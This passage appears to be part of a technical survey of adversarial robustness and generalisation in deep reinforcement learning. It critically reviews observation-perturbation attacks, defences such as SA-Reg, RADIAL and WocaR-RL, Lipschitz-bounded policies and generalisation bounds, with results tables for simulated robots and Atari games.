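Finding the best policy is harder, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example that has three states and two actions. In state 1, only action 2 earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3, only action 1 does. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary optimal policy has a value of 100 in every state. If the adversary may show any state in place of any other, it can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces the value to 0. Choosing at random has a value of 50 in every state, because the choice doesn't depend on the observation. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 100 in states 2 and 3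 but 0 in state 1, where that action leaves the agent stuck. No policy is best in all three states. They conclude that an optimal policy need not exist under attack, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower set of perturbations, which excludes any observation that would change the optimal action. The adversary could then no longer show state 2 in place of state 1. Under this restriction, an optimal robust policy exists and is also optimal without an attack. Whether robustness must reduce return therefore depends on how strong the adversary is. Near a sharp decision boundary, even a small error can make two states with different optimal actions look the same.

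### SA-Reg

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss of return under the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for a true state and an allowed observation. This bound led them to a smoothness penalty, SA-Reg. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ, the penalty is the squared change in the mean action under the worst observation in B(s), divided by 2σ² and averaged over the visited states, which is almost the penalty that SR²L applies to TRPO. They searched for the worst observation by noisy gradient steps and also tried a convex relaxation, which gives a proven upper limit on the change in action. Training with the relaxation lowers this limit, which holds for every observation in B(s), including those a search would miss. For discrete actions, their penalty applies when an allowed observation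 could bring another action's score close to or above that of the preferred one.

The policies were tested with increasingly sophisticated attacks. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) searches for the observation that changes the action most. The robust Sarsa attack (RS) first trains a new critic for the finished policy, then searches for the observation that leads to the lowest-value action. This critic has its own smoothness penalty, because the gradients of a jagged critic mislead the search.

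The table shows the return without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The attacks could change each normalised observation variable by up to 0.05 on the walker and up to 0.075 on the other two robots.

| Return without / under attack | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO trained on attacked observations | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
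| SA-Reg, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-Reg, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Simply attacking the agent in half of its training steps ruined its performance, while the SA-Reg penalty raised the return under attack on all three robots and lowered the return without an attack little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per method, and most of the agents trained with SA-Reg were more robust than the ordinary ones, so the gain is not due to one lucky run.

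The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of policy. On the walker, MAD hardly harmed even the ordinary agent, which still scored 4,469, but RS reduced its score to 914. The ordinary agent would have seemed robust if it had been tested only with MAD.

In the Atari game Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 made an ordinary agent lose 0–21 instead of winning 21–0. The agent trained with SA-Reg and convex relaxation still won 21–0. The bounds proved that no allowed perturbation could change its action in any frame of its test games, which also guaranteed the score. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, the proof covered only 47.5% of the frames. The agent scored about as well under attack as without one, but that score was not guaranteed. If even one action may change, the game can enter states that the proof does not cover. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider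 it impossible to certify the return for most tasks.

### RADIAL and the cost of a wrong action

SA-Reg treats every change of action alike. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which gives more weight to changes that cost more. For discrete actions, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit on the value of the chosen action a and an upper limit on that of each alternative y, over all observations within ε. With D as the difference between their unperturbed values, the penalty for y is

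D · max(0, upper limit of Q(s, y) − lower limit of Q(s, a) + D/2).

The last term adds a safety margin of half the difference between the action values. In the earlier example, L = 5 and the values are 1.0 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.4 and the margin is 0.2. If the limits are exact, the values can move by 0.1 at ε = 0.02, so the alternative's upper limit is 0.7, the chosen action's lower limit is 0.9, and the penalty is 0. At ε = 0.04, both limits are 0.8 and the penalty is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the values were 1.0 and 0.96 instead, their ranges would overlap far more at ε = 0.04, but the penalty would be only 0.015 because choosing the wrong action would lose little value.

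That formula does not work for continuous actions. For them, RADIAL assumes the worst case within the limits, giving actions that did better than average their lowest possible probability and actions that did worse their highest. The penalty is PPO's usual loss computed with these probabilities.

On RoadRunner, agents trained with SA-Reg and with RADIAL against perturbations of 1/255 both scored about 44,000 at that strength. At 5/255, the SA-Reg agent's score fell to 3,350 and the RADIAL agent's to 23,820. The ranking was less clear on simulated robots. On the cheetah, the ordinarily trained agent scored 5,179 under the MAD attack with ε = 0.075, more than either robust agent. With ε = 0.15, it scored only 1,484, while the SA-Reg agent scored 4,173 and the RADIAL agent 4,009. MAD was the only attack reported for the robots, and it had already proved weak on the walker.

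Oikarinen and colleagues also introduced the greedy worst-case reward, a score that does not depend on a specific attack. At each step, the program uses limits on the network's outputs to find every action that some perturbation might trigger, takes the one with the lowest value, and continues playing. An ordinary agent trained with A3C, an older actor-critic method, lost no points on Pong under a gradient attack of size 1/255, but its greedy worst-case reward was −21, the lowest possible. The attack may have missed harmful perturbations. The limits are also loose for a network trained without them, so the score may include actions that no perturbation can trigger.

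### WocaR-RL and where the policy goes

A policy can be smooth and still lead the agent through places where a tiny error is fatal. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both get the agent home when there is no attack. In the closed-loop example, the policy with k = 1.2 stays within 1.2ε of its path, or 0.12 metres when ε = 0.1. This makes a path 0.1 metres from a cliff unsafe but a path one metre away safe, even though the policies that follow them have the same slope.

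Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second critic to estimate the value under the worst attack. Its target for a state and action is

r + γ min Q_w(s′, a′), where a′ is any action that an allowed observation of s′ could trigger.

A convex relaxation gives a set containing all these actions, and gradient descent searches it for the worst one. The critic learns from experience the agent has already collected, so the method doesn't require training an attacker. Training the actor to achieve a high value under both critics then steers it away from the cliff. WocaR-RL also includes a smoothness penalty like SA-Reg, but gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most.

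Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-RL with PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. On the walker, WocaR-RL had a 20% higher return under the strongest attack and needed about half the samples and time. The WocaR-RL agent also learned to lower its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which may be a sign that it overfit to the attacker it trained against.

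### What the bounds prove

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive one kind of bound for all three methods. Let G be the return without an attack minus the return under the worst attack, R the largest reward in absolute value, and T the average total variation distance between the policy's actions with the true and the worst observation. The average is over the states that the policy visits without an attack. Then

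G ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · T.

The factor corrects an error in the 2020 paper, which had 2R(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²). For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the correction raises it only from 19,802 to 20,000. The main problem is the factor's size. With rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so G can never exceed 200. The bound already reaches 200 at T = 0.01, so it gives no information for larger T.

An average distance of 0.01 is small. A Gaussian policy with a one-dimensional action reaches it when the perturbation moves the mean by 0.025σ. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the policy's Lipschitz constant would have to be below 0.1 to guarantee a useful bound. For a deterministic policy, any change in the action gives a distance of 1. The bound therefore justifies penalising changes in the action, but it can't certify the resulting policies.

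For RADIAL, Andam and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The first corresponds to RADIAL's penalty and measures how much worse the actions taken under attack are than the policy's own. The second accounts for the change in visited states and is again a large factor times T. RADIAL lowers only the first part, which is a plausible reason to add SA-Reg.

The bound for WocaR-RL reduces to the SA-Reg bound B given above. It has the form G ≤ −X + 2B, where X is the average advantage of the policy's own actions over the attacked ones, divided by 1 − γ. By a standard identity that the paper uses elsewhere, X equals G, so the bound simplifies to G ≤ B. It therefore shows no separate benefit from WocaR-RL's extra critic, and only experiments support combining that critic with SA-Reg.

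### Learned attackers and an adaptive penalty

MAD and RS choose each perturbation without planning ahead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a stronger attack, SA-RL, which treats the trained policy as part of the environment and trains a second policy to choose the perturbations. The attacker is trained to minimize the victim's total reward, so it can learn to unbalance a robot over many steps. The later PA-AD attack also uses reinforcement learning, but more efficiently.

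Li and colleagues tested an ordinary Hopper policy against several kinds of observation error, all with the same bound ε. Its score fell from 3,081 without errors to 2,923 with random errors, 1,763 under the MAD attack, 756 under RS and 79 under SA-RL. Robustness figures from before these attacks were developed are therefore likely to be too high.

Andam and colleagues tested SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL against 2,328 attackers per method and robot, each with different settings, from the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD families. They also replaced the fixed penalty weight λ with one that adapts. The user states which fraction η of the return the policy may lose under attack. After each batch of experience, λ rises if the bound on the loss exceeds this tolerance and falls if it doesn't:

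λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − η|J|)),

where C is the bound, J the current return and ν a step size. The program also rescales the gradient of C to the length of the return's gradient, so λ alone sets the balance between them. The authors call the family RaC. A third variant, RaC-Mono, instead requires the worst-case return never to fall from one update to the next.

| Return without / under the worst attack | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
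|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
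| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

The smoothness penalty clearly failed for the walker trained with SA-Reg alone. Its return fell from 6,129 to 401 under SA-RL, with a standard deviation of about 2,100, so some episodes probably still went well. The way Andam and colleagues chose the agents may partly explain the failure. They first kept those with the highest return without an attack, which favours weak penalties, and then discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. In the 2020 tests, a walker with SA-Reg kept half its return under RS at the same ε.

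Adding SA-Reg to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the worst return on all three robots. WocaR-RL failed without a smoothness penalty, but this is weak evidence about the original 2022 version, which had one.

The adaptive weight helped SA-Reg greatly on the walker, by about 1,000 on the cheetah, and not at all on the hopper. But η does not predict the actual loss. With η at 50%, the RaC-SA cheetah lost 4% of its return under RS, and with η at 20%, the RaC-SA hopper lost 46%. One reason is the bound, which would require T to be below 0.001 for a tolerance of 20% at a return of 100, with R = 1 and γ = 0.99. The program also omits some terms of the bound and estimates R from observed rewards, so it can't guarantee that the policy stays within the tolerance.

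The evaluation runs many attacks against a small number of policies. Each entry in the table describes one selected policy, so the results give little indication of how another training run would turn out. The comparison also lacks an ordinary PPO agent. Evaluating all eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 processor hours, which explains why few papers test this thoroughly.

It is still unclear how much return an agent must lose to become robust. When Li and colleagues trained agents directly against the strongest adversary, the agents' return without an attack fell by 32% to 72%. On the ant, the ordinary policy scored 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst attack, while the robust one scored 1,709 and 1,648. They attribute the loss to the training process, because a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies at which gradient ascent gets stuck. They report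 better results when they adjust the adversary's strength during training. On the walker, RaC-Radial scored 5,585 without an attack and 4,644 under attack, which also suggests that the loss can be much smaller, at least in the best of many training runs.

### Bounded networks on a pendulum

Barbara and colleagues tested policies with a built-in Lipschitz bound instead of a penalty, first on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing up and balance. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and the other. An ordinary network learned such switches and had an average return of −153. A network of sandwich layers with a bound of 4 learned a smoother policy, with a return of −157.

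Barbara and colleagues then delayed the observations by two steps, or 0.1 seconds. The bounded policy still held the pendulum upright, but the ordinary policy no longer could. An adversary that shifted the observation by up to 0.11 produced the same outcome, except that the bounded policy oscillated slightly. The attack was strong because the simulator was differentiable, so the program could search for the sequence of errors that lowered the return most.

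Across ten training runs for each Lipschitz bound, robustness to delays and attacks declined steadily as the bound rose. But the policy performed worse with a bound of 3. As with k in the closed-loop example, the best slope was not the smallest. The comparison is also fair to the ordinary network, since the training settings had been tuned for it and the bounded networks used them unchanged.

### Four kinds of layer in Pong

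In the second test, Barbara and colleagues compared spectral normalisation, almost-orthogonal layers, orthogonal layers built with the Cayley transform, and sandwich layers on Pong played from images. They trained four policies for each combination of layer type and Lipschitz bound. The last three columns of the table give the smallest perturbation, in units of pixel value, that made the policy lose on average. One column is for random noise. The other two are for perturbations found by a gradient search that maximises the change in the policy's output, with a limit on either the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the change in each pixel.

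| Layer and bound | Steepest slope found | Score without attack | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation, 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Almost-orthogonal, 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley, 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
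| Sandwich, 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 scored about half a point lower than the ordinary network but withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large. The gain against random noise was only slightly less than a factor of two. Tightening the bound to 5 lowered both the score and the robustness, although Barbara and colleagues note that these policies may not have finished training.

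Policies with the same steepest slope can differ in score and robustness. With a bound of 100, spectral normalisation and sandwich layers both produced policies with a steepest slope of about 42, but the sandwich policy scored higher and withstood Euclidean attacks twice as large. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because a policy that wins narrowly needs only a small perturbation to lose. The last three columns therefore reflect skill as well as robustness. With bounds of 20 or less, the spectrally normalised and almost-orthogonal networks never learned to win.

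The steepest slope was about 100 times smaller in the sandwich network with a bound of 10 than in the ordinary network, but the attack size rose by a much smaller factor. Because Pong has discrete actions, this would be expected if the gaps between the action scores shrank along with the slope. The gradient search ignores the score of the game, so it favours smooth policies, as does the search in SR²L's tests. An attacker trained to make the policy lose might need much smaller perturbations, but the study did not include one.

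*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) tested policies that learn by copying an expert, instead of from reward, against trained attackers. At each noise level, the study trained adversarial and RS attackers four times and tested the policy 75 times against each. Policies with lower Lipschitz constants generally lost less return under attack but did somewhat worse without noise.

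### Changes that no small ε covers

All these methods define a small perturbation by its distance from the true observation, but some harmless-looking changes are large by that measure. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel by about 25/255, which is 25 times the limit used to train the Atari agents. Rotating the image by a few degrees can change pixels at the edge of an object from black to white. Oikarinen and colleagues list such changes as a limitation of their method and describe them as more realistic for cameras on cars and robots.

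*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested Atari agents on compression artefacts and on changes in brightness, contrast and rotation. Ordinary agents were more robust than those trained with SA-Reg or RADIAL. These changes move the image further from the original than the errors used in robust training, which explains why the protection fails, but not why the robustly trained agents did worse than ordinary ones. One possible explanation is that training against tiny errors in every pixel leads a network to rely on large contrasts in the image, which a change in brightness or contrast alters most.

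## Generalisation to unseen states and environments

The case for a small Lipschitz constant is strongest when a trained robot meets a new state that lies between states it has already visited, and it weakens as the differences from training grow. A new environment may come from the same source as the training environments, such as another randomly generated racetrack, or it may differ systematically, for example because the lighting has changed or the robot carries a heavier load.

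### States between the demonstrations

The clearest result concerns imitation learning, where a policy π copies an expert policy π* from recorded states and actions. Suppose that the learner has Lipschitz constant α, the expert has constant α*, and every state s lies within δ of some demonstrated state x. If the learner matches the expert exactly at x, then

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖ ≤ ‖π(s) − π(x)‖ + ‖π*(x) − π*(s)‖ ≤ (α + α*)δ.

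If a state s lies within δ of a demonstrated state x, moving from x to s changes the learner's action by at most αδ and the expert's by at most α*δ, where α and α* are the Lipschitz constants of their policies. The two actions at s therefore differ by at most (α + α*)δ, plus any error the learner makes at x. With α = α* = 2, δ = 0.1 and no error at x, the bound is 0.4. The actions can differ by this much halfway between two demonstrated states, where the expert's action may have risen by 0.2 and the learner's fallen by 0.2.

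Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, prove a version of this bound for demonstrations that start in random states. They point out that a larger α lets the learner fit the demonstrations better but can increase its error between them. For example, suppose the expert's policy is a = −2s for s between −1 and 1. A learner with α = 1 is wrong by at least 1 at one of the ends, however many demonstrations it has. A learner with α = 20 can match every demonstration, but with δ = 0.1 the bound on its error between them is 2.2, compared with 0.4 for α = 2. The best choice here is α = 2, the expert's constant, which the learner usually doesn't know.

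The bound is useful only if δ is small, and keeping δ small in high dimensions takes an enormous number of demonstrations. If each state variable lies between 0 and 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in 12 dimensions. About 760 random states are enough to hit all 100 cells with 95% probability. Visiting each of the 10¹² cells once, at 50 states per second, would take more than 600 years. Even then, δ would be larger in 12 dimensions, because the distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is 0.17, compared with 0.07 in two dimensions.

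Demonstrations rarely need to cover the whole state space. A walking robot, for example, repeats similar movements, so its states stay near a much smaller set, which a few demonstrations may cover well. The bound is weak for states far from that set, so the learner must stay near it.

### Staying near the expert

Al Makdah and colleagues therefore also prove that the learner stays in the region that the demonstrations cover. Suppose that the expert multiplies the distance to the goal by at most q at each step, with q < 1. Let an action error of 1 move the next state by at most ℓ, let the learner's action error be at most ε, and let its sensors be wrong by at most ζ. The distance x to the goal then satisfies

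next x ≤ qx + ℓ(ε + αζ).

The learner never leaves a ball of radius r around the goal if ℓ(ε + αζ) ≤ (1 − q)r, and its long-run distance to the goal is at most ℓ(ε + αζ)/(1 − q). With q = 0.9, ℓ = 0.1, ε = 0.4, α = 2 and ζ = 0.1, this bound is 0.6, so demonstrations covering a ball of radius 1 suffice. With q = 0.95, the bound is 1.2 and the guarantee fails for the same ball. The guarantee therefore depends on both a smooth learner and an expert that corrects deviations quickly.

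The full theorem also requires Lipschitz dynamics and a cost that curves upwards in every direction, which excludes many tasks with obstacles. Under these conditions, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most a constant times the learner's largest action error, plus a smaller squared term. The bound on the extra cost caused by sensor errors rises with α.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle with four state variables had to follow a path. The expert was a linear controller with Lipschitz constant 0.51. A learner whose Lipschitz constant was limited to α = 1 reproduced the expert exactly, while one with α = 0.1 followed the path poorly. With sensor errors of up to 0.5, the expert and the learner with α = 1 got worse, but the learner with α = 0.1 performed almost the same. A wheeled robot showed the same pattern, with an expert whose constant was 16.65 and learners limited to 50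 and 0.5.

These experiments confirm that a learner with a smaller Lipschitz constant than its expert loses performance, but they do not show that a higher limit on the constant harms generalisation. On the vehicle task, raising α above 0.51 had no effect because the demonstrations already determined the policy. An experiment to test the (α + α*)δ term would need to use far fewer demonstrations. The learners were also not neural networks. Their training algorithm assigned an action to each of many sampled states and limited the difference between the actions at linked states to α times the distance between those states.

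### New environments from the same source

Reinforcement learning usually has no expert, and the main measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between a policy's average return in training environments and in new ones. A small gap doesn't mean the policy is good, because a policy that never moves may fail everywhere and so have a gap of zero.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, bound the generalisation gap by separating an environment's randomness from the policy. They treat all the random numbers for an episode as drawn before it starts, such as those that determine every gust of wind that will hit a drone. The episode's return is then a fixed function of the policy, and a new environment is a new list of random numbers. Problems that allow this separation are called reparameterizable.

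If a policy is chosen in advance and its returns lie between 0 and 100, its average return over 128 episodes is within 12 of the true average with 95% probability. This bound does not apply to a policy trained on those same episodes, because training selected it for doing well on them. A bound for a trained policy must therefore hold for every policy that training could have chosen. Smoothness helps because policies with similar weights then have similar returns and need not be counted separately.

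Suppose that two policies differ by D in their weights and face the same gusts. In any given state, their actions differ by at most L_θD, where L_θ is the policy's Lipschitz constant in its weights. Let eₜ be the distance between the two resulting states at step t. It starts at 0 and satisfies

eₜ₊₁ ≤ νeₜ + L_a L_θ D, with ν = L_s + L_a L_π.

As before, L_s and L_a are the constants of the dynamics and L_π is the policy's. Adding up the steps gives eₜ ≤ L_a L_θ D(1 + ν + … + νᵗ⁻¹). Multiplying by the reward's constant L_r and summing over an episode of steps 0 to T gives the Lipschitz constant of the return in the weights:

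β = L_r L_a L_θ · Σ γᵗ(1 + ν + … + νᵗ⁻¹).

For a policy with m weights and n training episodes, the gap is then at most about β√(m/n), plus the statistical error for a single policy. The bound depends on the policy's smoothness because a steeper policy raises ν, and the effect compounds over the episode.

The bound is discouragingly loose in the table's example, which uses T = 128, γ = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and a network of 65,600 weights, and sets L_r, L_a, L_θ and the unspecified factor in the bound to 1. The last column gives the number of episodes at which the bound falls below 129, the largest possible gap.

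| ν | Sum in β | Episodes before the bound says anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,190 | 5.6 million |
| 1 | 8,256 | 270 million |
| 1.1 | 22 million | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Such a bound can be informative for a very small policy in a strongly stable system. With ten weights and ν = 0.5, it guarantees that the gap is at most a tenth of its largest possible value after about 3,900 episodes. For ordinary networks it is never informative in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it grows extremely large with the number of weights and can't explain why large networks generalise. Like the earlier bound on the value function, it also doesn't account for the way the effects of the dynamics and the policy can cancel.

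### What happened when the temperature rose

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated linear system with fixed random matrices, using 128 training and 128 test episodes. The policy network ended in a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. They divided the scores by a temperature τ, so a higher temperature makes the policy flatter for fixed weights. Their proxy for the Lipschitz constant was the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, divided by τ.

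| Temperature | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.554 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
| Proxy, in thousands | 2,200 | 446 | 174 | 88 | 51 | 48 | 33 |

As the temperature τ rose a million-fold, the gap fell by 15% and the proxy fell by a factor of 67. Almost three quarters of the fall in the gap came between the two lowest temperatures. The text accompanying the results reverses the direction, stating that the gap decreases as τ decreases. The policy flattened by much less than a million-fold because training increased the product of the weight sizes about 15,000-fold in response to the higher temperature.

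The effect is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The results have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues observed that training was unstable and that the learning rate alone affected the gap. They do not report returns for each temperature, so a smaller gap could accompany a worse policy. The proxy is a loose upper bound. If we substitute its lowest value for L_π in the formula and set L_a = 1, the largest term in β has more than 570 digits.

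Making the environment smoother had a similarly small effect. Applying the temperature to the matrix that carries the state forward reduced the gap from 0.632 to 0.590, and applying it to the matrix that carries the action's effect reduced the gap from 0.612 to 0.594.

The same work examines a systematic difference between training and testing. A different starting state enters the bound once, while a change in the dynamics adds an error at every step. Adding a random vector of length 1,000 to the starting state gave a gap of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for length 1. Adding vectors of the same lengths to the dynamics gave gaps of 73,300 and 11, respectively. Apparently, the effect of the starting state faded, but the system could not recover from a disturbance repeated at every step. These tests did not vary the policy's smoothness.

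### When irrelevant pixels are far apart

Smoothness in the raw input can be the wrong goal for a policy that sees camera images. An image of 84 by 84 pixels with three colour channels consists of 21,168 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Replacing the background might change 80% of these numbers by 0.3 each, a Euclidean distance of 39. A movement of the robot's leg might change only 400 numbers by 0.3 each, a distance of 6. If a single Lipschitz constant is to keep the policy's response to the new background below 0.1, it must be below 0.0026. The policy could then change its action by only 0.015 when the leg moves, and could hardly control the robot.

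A good policy should ignore the background and react strongly to the robot's leg. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) therefore split the policy into an encoder φ, which turns the image into a shorter vector, and a part that chooses the action from this vector. They consider distractors, such as a new background or a change in the robot's colour, which turn an image s into f(s) but leave the task unchanged.

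Their first bound limits the loss of return by the distance between the images f(s) and s, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the encoder, the rest of the policy and the reward. For the background above, that distance is 39. Their second bound replaces that distance with ρ, the largest distance between the encoder's outputs φ(f(s)) and φ(s). If the encoder's output doesn't depend on the background, ρ is 0 and so is this part of the bound, even if the output changes sharply with the leg.

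Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping ρ small matters most, because the designer can't control the differences in the dynamics and starting states. They also infer that the encoder's Lipschitz constant must be at most ρ divided by the largest change in the image. That condition is sufficient for a small ρ but not necessary. With ρ = 0, it would require an encoder that gives the same output for every image, including images of different leg positions.

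Both bounds also omit the closed loop, because their proofs compare rewards along the same sequence of states with and without the distractor. In practice, a distracted policy chooses different actions and so reaches different states. Each step can add a state error of up to L_a L_π ρ, which then grows or shrinks by the factor ν, as in the bound of Wang and colleagues. A small ρ still helps, but the loss can be much larger than the formula gives.

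Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption that policies are Lipschitz by sampling 10,000 pairs of states for two trained agents, with and without a video playing in the background. They found the largest ratio between the change in action and the change in the encoder's output, and took the existence of this maximum as evidence that the condition holds. This check is uninformative because the ratios in a finite sample almost always have a finite maximum, even if the policy has a jump.

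They also compared six methods for learning from images and report that the results support their theory. The methods differ in many ways, including artificial changes to the training images, auxiliary training objectives and an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. The comparison is evidence that learning to ignore irrelevant parts of the image helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a smaller Lipschitz constant. One method, SODA, trains its encoder to give similar outputs for different views of the same state, which smooths the policy only along input changes that shouldn't affect its actions.

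### New values of a known parameter

Friction, mass and other physical parameters are easier to handle than backgrounds, because small changes in them usually have small, predictable effects. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) call such a parameter the context, which the policy observes and which stays constant during an episode. They ask how well a policy can work in new contexts if the agent can collect experience in only one.

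The first theorem keeps the policy fixed and bounds how much Q can change when the rewards and dynamics change slightly, much like the earlier bound for changed dynamics. It requires γL(1 + L_π) < 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state and action together, and L_π is that of the policy. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy's actions can barely vary with the state. With γ = 0.9 and L = 0.5, L_π can be as high as 1.2, but the bound is still loose. Suppose, for these values of γ and L, that L_π = 1, rewards are at most 1 in size with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the change in dynamics moves next states by up to 0.01. The bound on the change in Q is then 1.8, while the highest possible value is 10.

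The practical method requires knowing how the environment changes with the context. For each recorded transition, the program uses derivatives to estimate what would have happened in a nearby context, and adds the estimate to the training data. Suppose a push increases the speed of a 1 kg cart by 0.1 metres per second. Near 1 kg, this gain falls at a rate of 0.1 metres per second per added kilogram, so the program predicts a gain of 0.09 at 1.1 kg and 0.08 at 1.2 kg. The exact gains are 0.0909 and 0.0833. Doubling the change in mass makes the error nearly four times as large, from 0.0009 to 0.0033.

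Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in Q also grows with the square of the change in context, under a similar limit on the discount factor. They report that their method generalises about as well as domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many different environments. The improvement comes from the derivatives of the dynamics and rewards. The policy's Lipschitz constant is used only to keep the approximation error finite. The guarantee of a good final policy assumes that some policy with that constant is nearly optimal in every context.

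### Small datasets and the slope of the expert

To isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant, an experiment would have to change only that constant, check that the policies do equally well in training, and compare their returns in new environments. The temperature experiment comes closest, but it includes no returns from new environments. The transfer of CAPS from simulation to a real drone and the tests of smoothed critics under changed mass and friction don't isolate the effect either, because other parts of the training also changed.

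*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) compares smoothing methods while keeping the rest of the learning algorithm the same. The comparison uses offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out its own actions. The base method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to increase the critic's estimate while staying close to the recorded actions. The researchers trained it on only 10,000 transitions per task, so the policy was likely to meet states missing from the data.

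The table shows average scores over three simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah and a walker), with five training runs per task. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance. The medium data come from a partly trained policy, and the mixed data combine medium and expert behaviour.

| Added to TD3+BC | Medium data | Mixed data | Expert data | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
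| CAPS | 32.2 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 26.3 |
| L2C2 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| LipsNet | 19.6 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Derivative matching | 38.9 | 38.6 | 59.9 | 45.8 |

CAPS and L2C2 nearly doubled the average score. This is the best evidence in this group that smoothing helps when data are scarce, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. CAPS raised the score on the hopper's expert data from 23.2 to 57.1, with a standard deviation of 29.7, and on the walker's expert data only from 2.7 to 3.9. LipsNet raised the score on four tasks and lowered it on five. Cheng and colleagues attribute LipsNet's poor results to limited expressiveness, but they ran the competing methods either in their original configurations or with their own method's training settings, so better tuning might change the ranking.

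It is also unclear whether a smaller Lipschitz constant caused the gains, because the comparison reports the trained policies' scores but not their slopes. The original L2C2 hardly smoothed policies in several earlier studies, yet here it improved scores slightly more than CAPS did. Both penalties may help for another reason, such as limiting how far the actor follows errors in the critic.

The most successful method, derivative matching, doesn't try to make the policy flat. Each pair of successive transitions contains a change in the state, s′ − s, and a change in the action, a′ − a. The actor's loss gains the term

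‖J(s)(s′ − s) − (a′ − a)‖²,

where J is the policy's Jacobian. If the state moves by 0.1 and the recorded action changes by 1, the term is zero when the policy has slope 10 in that direction. The temporal penalty of CAPS would instead push the action in both states towards the same value. Derivative matching therefore teaches the policy how steep the recorded behaviour was, at least along the directions in which the robot moved.

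This difference matters most for expert data, where derivative matching scored 59.9 and the best smoothing penalty scored 21.7. The method also adds a term that aligns the critic's slopes with the recorded movement, so if that term contributed too, the comparison overstates the effect of the actor's term. In a test with another learning algorithm, Cheng and colleagues found that each term helped on its own.

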